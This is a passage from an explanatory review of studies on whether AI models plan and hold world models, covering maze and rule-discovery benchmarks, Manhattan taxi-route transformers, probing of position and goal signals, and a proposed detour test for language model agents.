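- noticing when one of the world's rules changes
- reaching a target arrangement without resetting

The researchers tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better on all three types of task, but the comparison favours people. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score was the 80th percentile of their results, while each model attempted each problem once. A model that solved a pass-or-fail problem 30% of the time would average 0.3 on single attempts, but it would score 1 if its score were the 80th percentile of 20 attempts.

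The difference in how people and models explored is more informative. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, compared with less than 7% for the two combined in every model. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had done before, as someone might to check a guess about a rule. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

A language model that plans well may still fail the third task if it works from the wrong rules, as MuZero and PlaNet did when their learned models were out of date. To distinguish this from poor planning, an experimenter could give the model the correct rules before the planning task and see how much its score improves.

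Scores rose steadily with the models' cost per problem in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because the models differ in much more than cost. A proper test would vary the reasoning budget of a single model.

### Other maze tests

A model's success can depend as much on the form of the answer as on the maze. *GraphWalk* (2026) put whole mazes into the prompts of seven older OpenAI models, up to o4-mini, and asked for a complete path. Without tools for exploring the maze step by step, the models failed to find valid paths even in small mazes, and their answers often jumped between cells that were not adjacent. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, only had to give one legal move at a time and saw the updated grid after each move. A model that can't write out a valid path may still reach the goal this way.

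*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) uses mazes without loops, so every choice at a junction is clearly right or wrong. Success doesn't require comparing two working routes, as was also true of the loop-free mazes that Knutson and colleagues used. The benchmark measures the total length of the false branches relative to the solution, though, so an experimenter could use it for the control that adds false leads without lengthening the solution. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) also asks models which of two cells is closer to a third, which is more like the comparison a planner has to make.

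### From taxi detours to closed passages

The best-known detour test for this kind of network predates most reasoning models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each network had to produce the turns from a given start to a given destination. One network learned from shortest paths, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from random walks through the streets.

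The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones and counted how often the whole ride stayed on real streets and reached its destination.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned a coherent street map. But unlike an obstacle test, this test closes no streets. The network has to continue from an unexpected location, so it can fail by losing track of its position.

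*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that this was the main problem for the network trained on random walks. Probes reliably identified 99.6% of the intersections from its activations, and editing its position signal usually made it choose the right move for the new position. A harsher version of the test replaced 75% of turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely. The network completed 63.1% of rides in this version, and 71.9% when the researchers strengthened the signal for its true position. The forced turns had mostly pushed the taxi into situations that were rare in training, with many moves behind it and a long way still to go. In those situations, the position signal weakened and the network confused one intersection with another.

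An accurate map is still not evidence of planning. The network chooses among legal turns using a signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass". When they removed the signal, the taxi kept to real streets but seldom reached distant destinations. When they fixed it to one direction, the taxi followed that direction. Following this signal along legal turns is close to distance greed and requires no comparison of routes. It works well in Manhattan, where streets rarely form deep dead ends, but it would lead an agent into the pocket on the example grid.

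Large language models may store connections in a form better suited to planning. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) reports that models with more than about ten billion parameters store relationships mainly as links between pairs of items and combine the links afterwards, instead of storing everything on one overall map. Editing the stored links implanted false memories that changed the models' answers in predictable ways. If models also store the passages of a maze as links, an experimenter could close a passage in a model's memory without changing the prompt and see whether the model takes another route.

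An experimenter can also adapt the obstacle test on the practice board for language model agents. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so the prompt has to supply its practice as a record of several trips by the upper route. The experimenter then shows the model the board with new walls at (5,6) and (5,7), which leave only the lower route, and compares three conditions: the model reasons freely, the model must answer immediately, or the experimenter edits the model's reasoning to include the false claim that the upper route is still open.

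If the model turns down only when it can reason in writing, and the false claim makes it go up again, it is relying on search or some other calculation in the text. If it turns down without writing anything, its activations contain enough information to find the turn, though a rule it learned about layouts could produce the same result. If it turns around only after reaching the new wall, it is finding the detour by moving. The experimenter should repeat the test with the control walls at (6,7) and (7,7).
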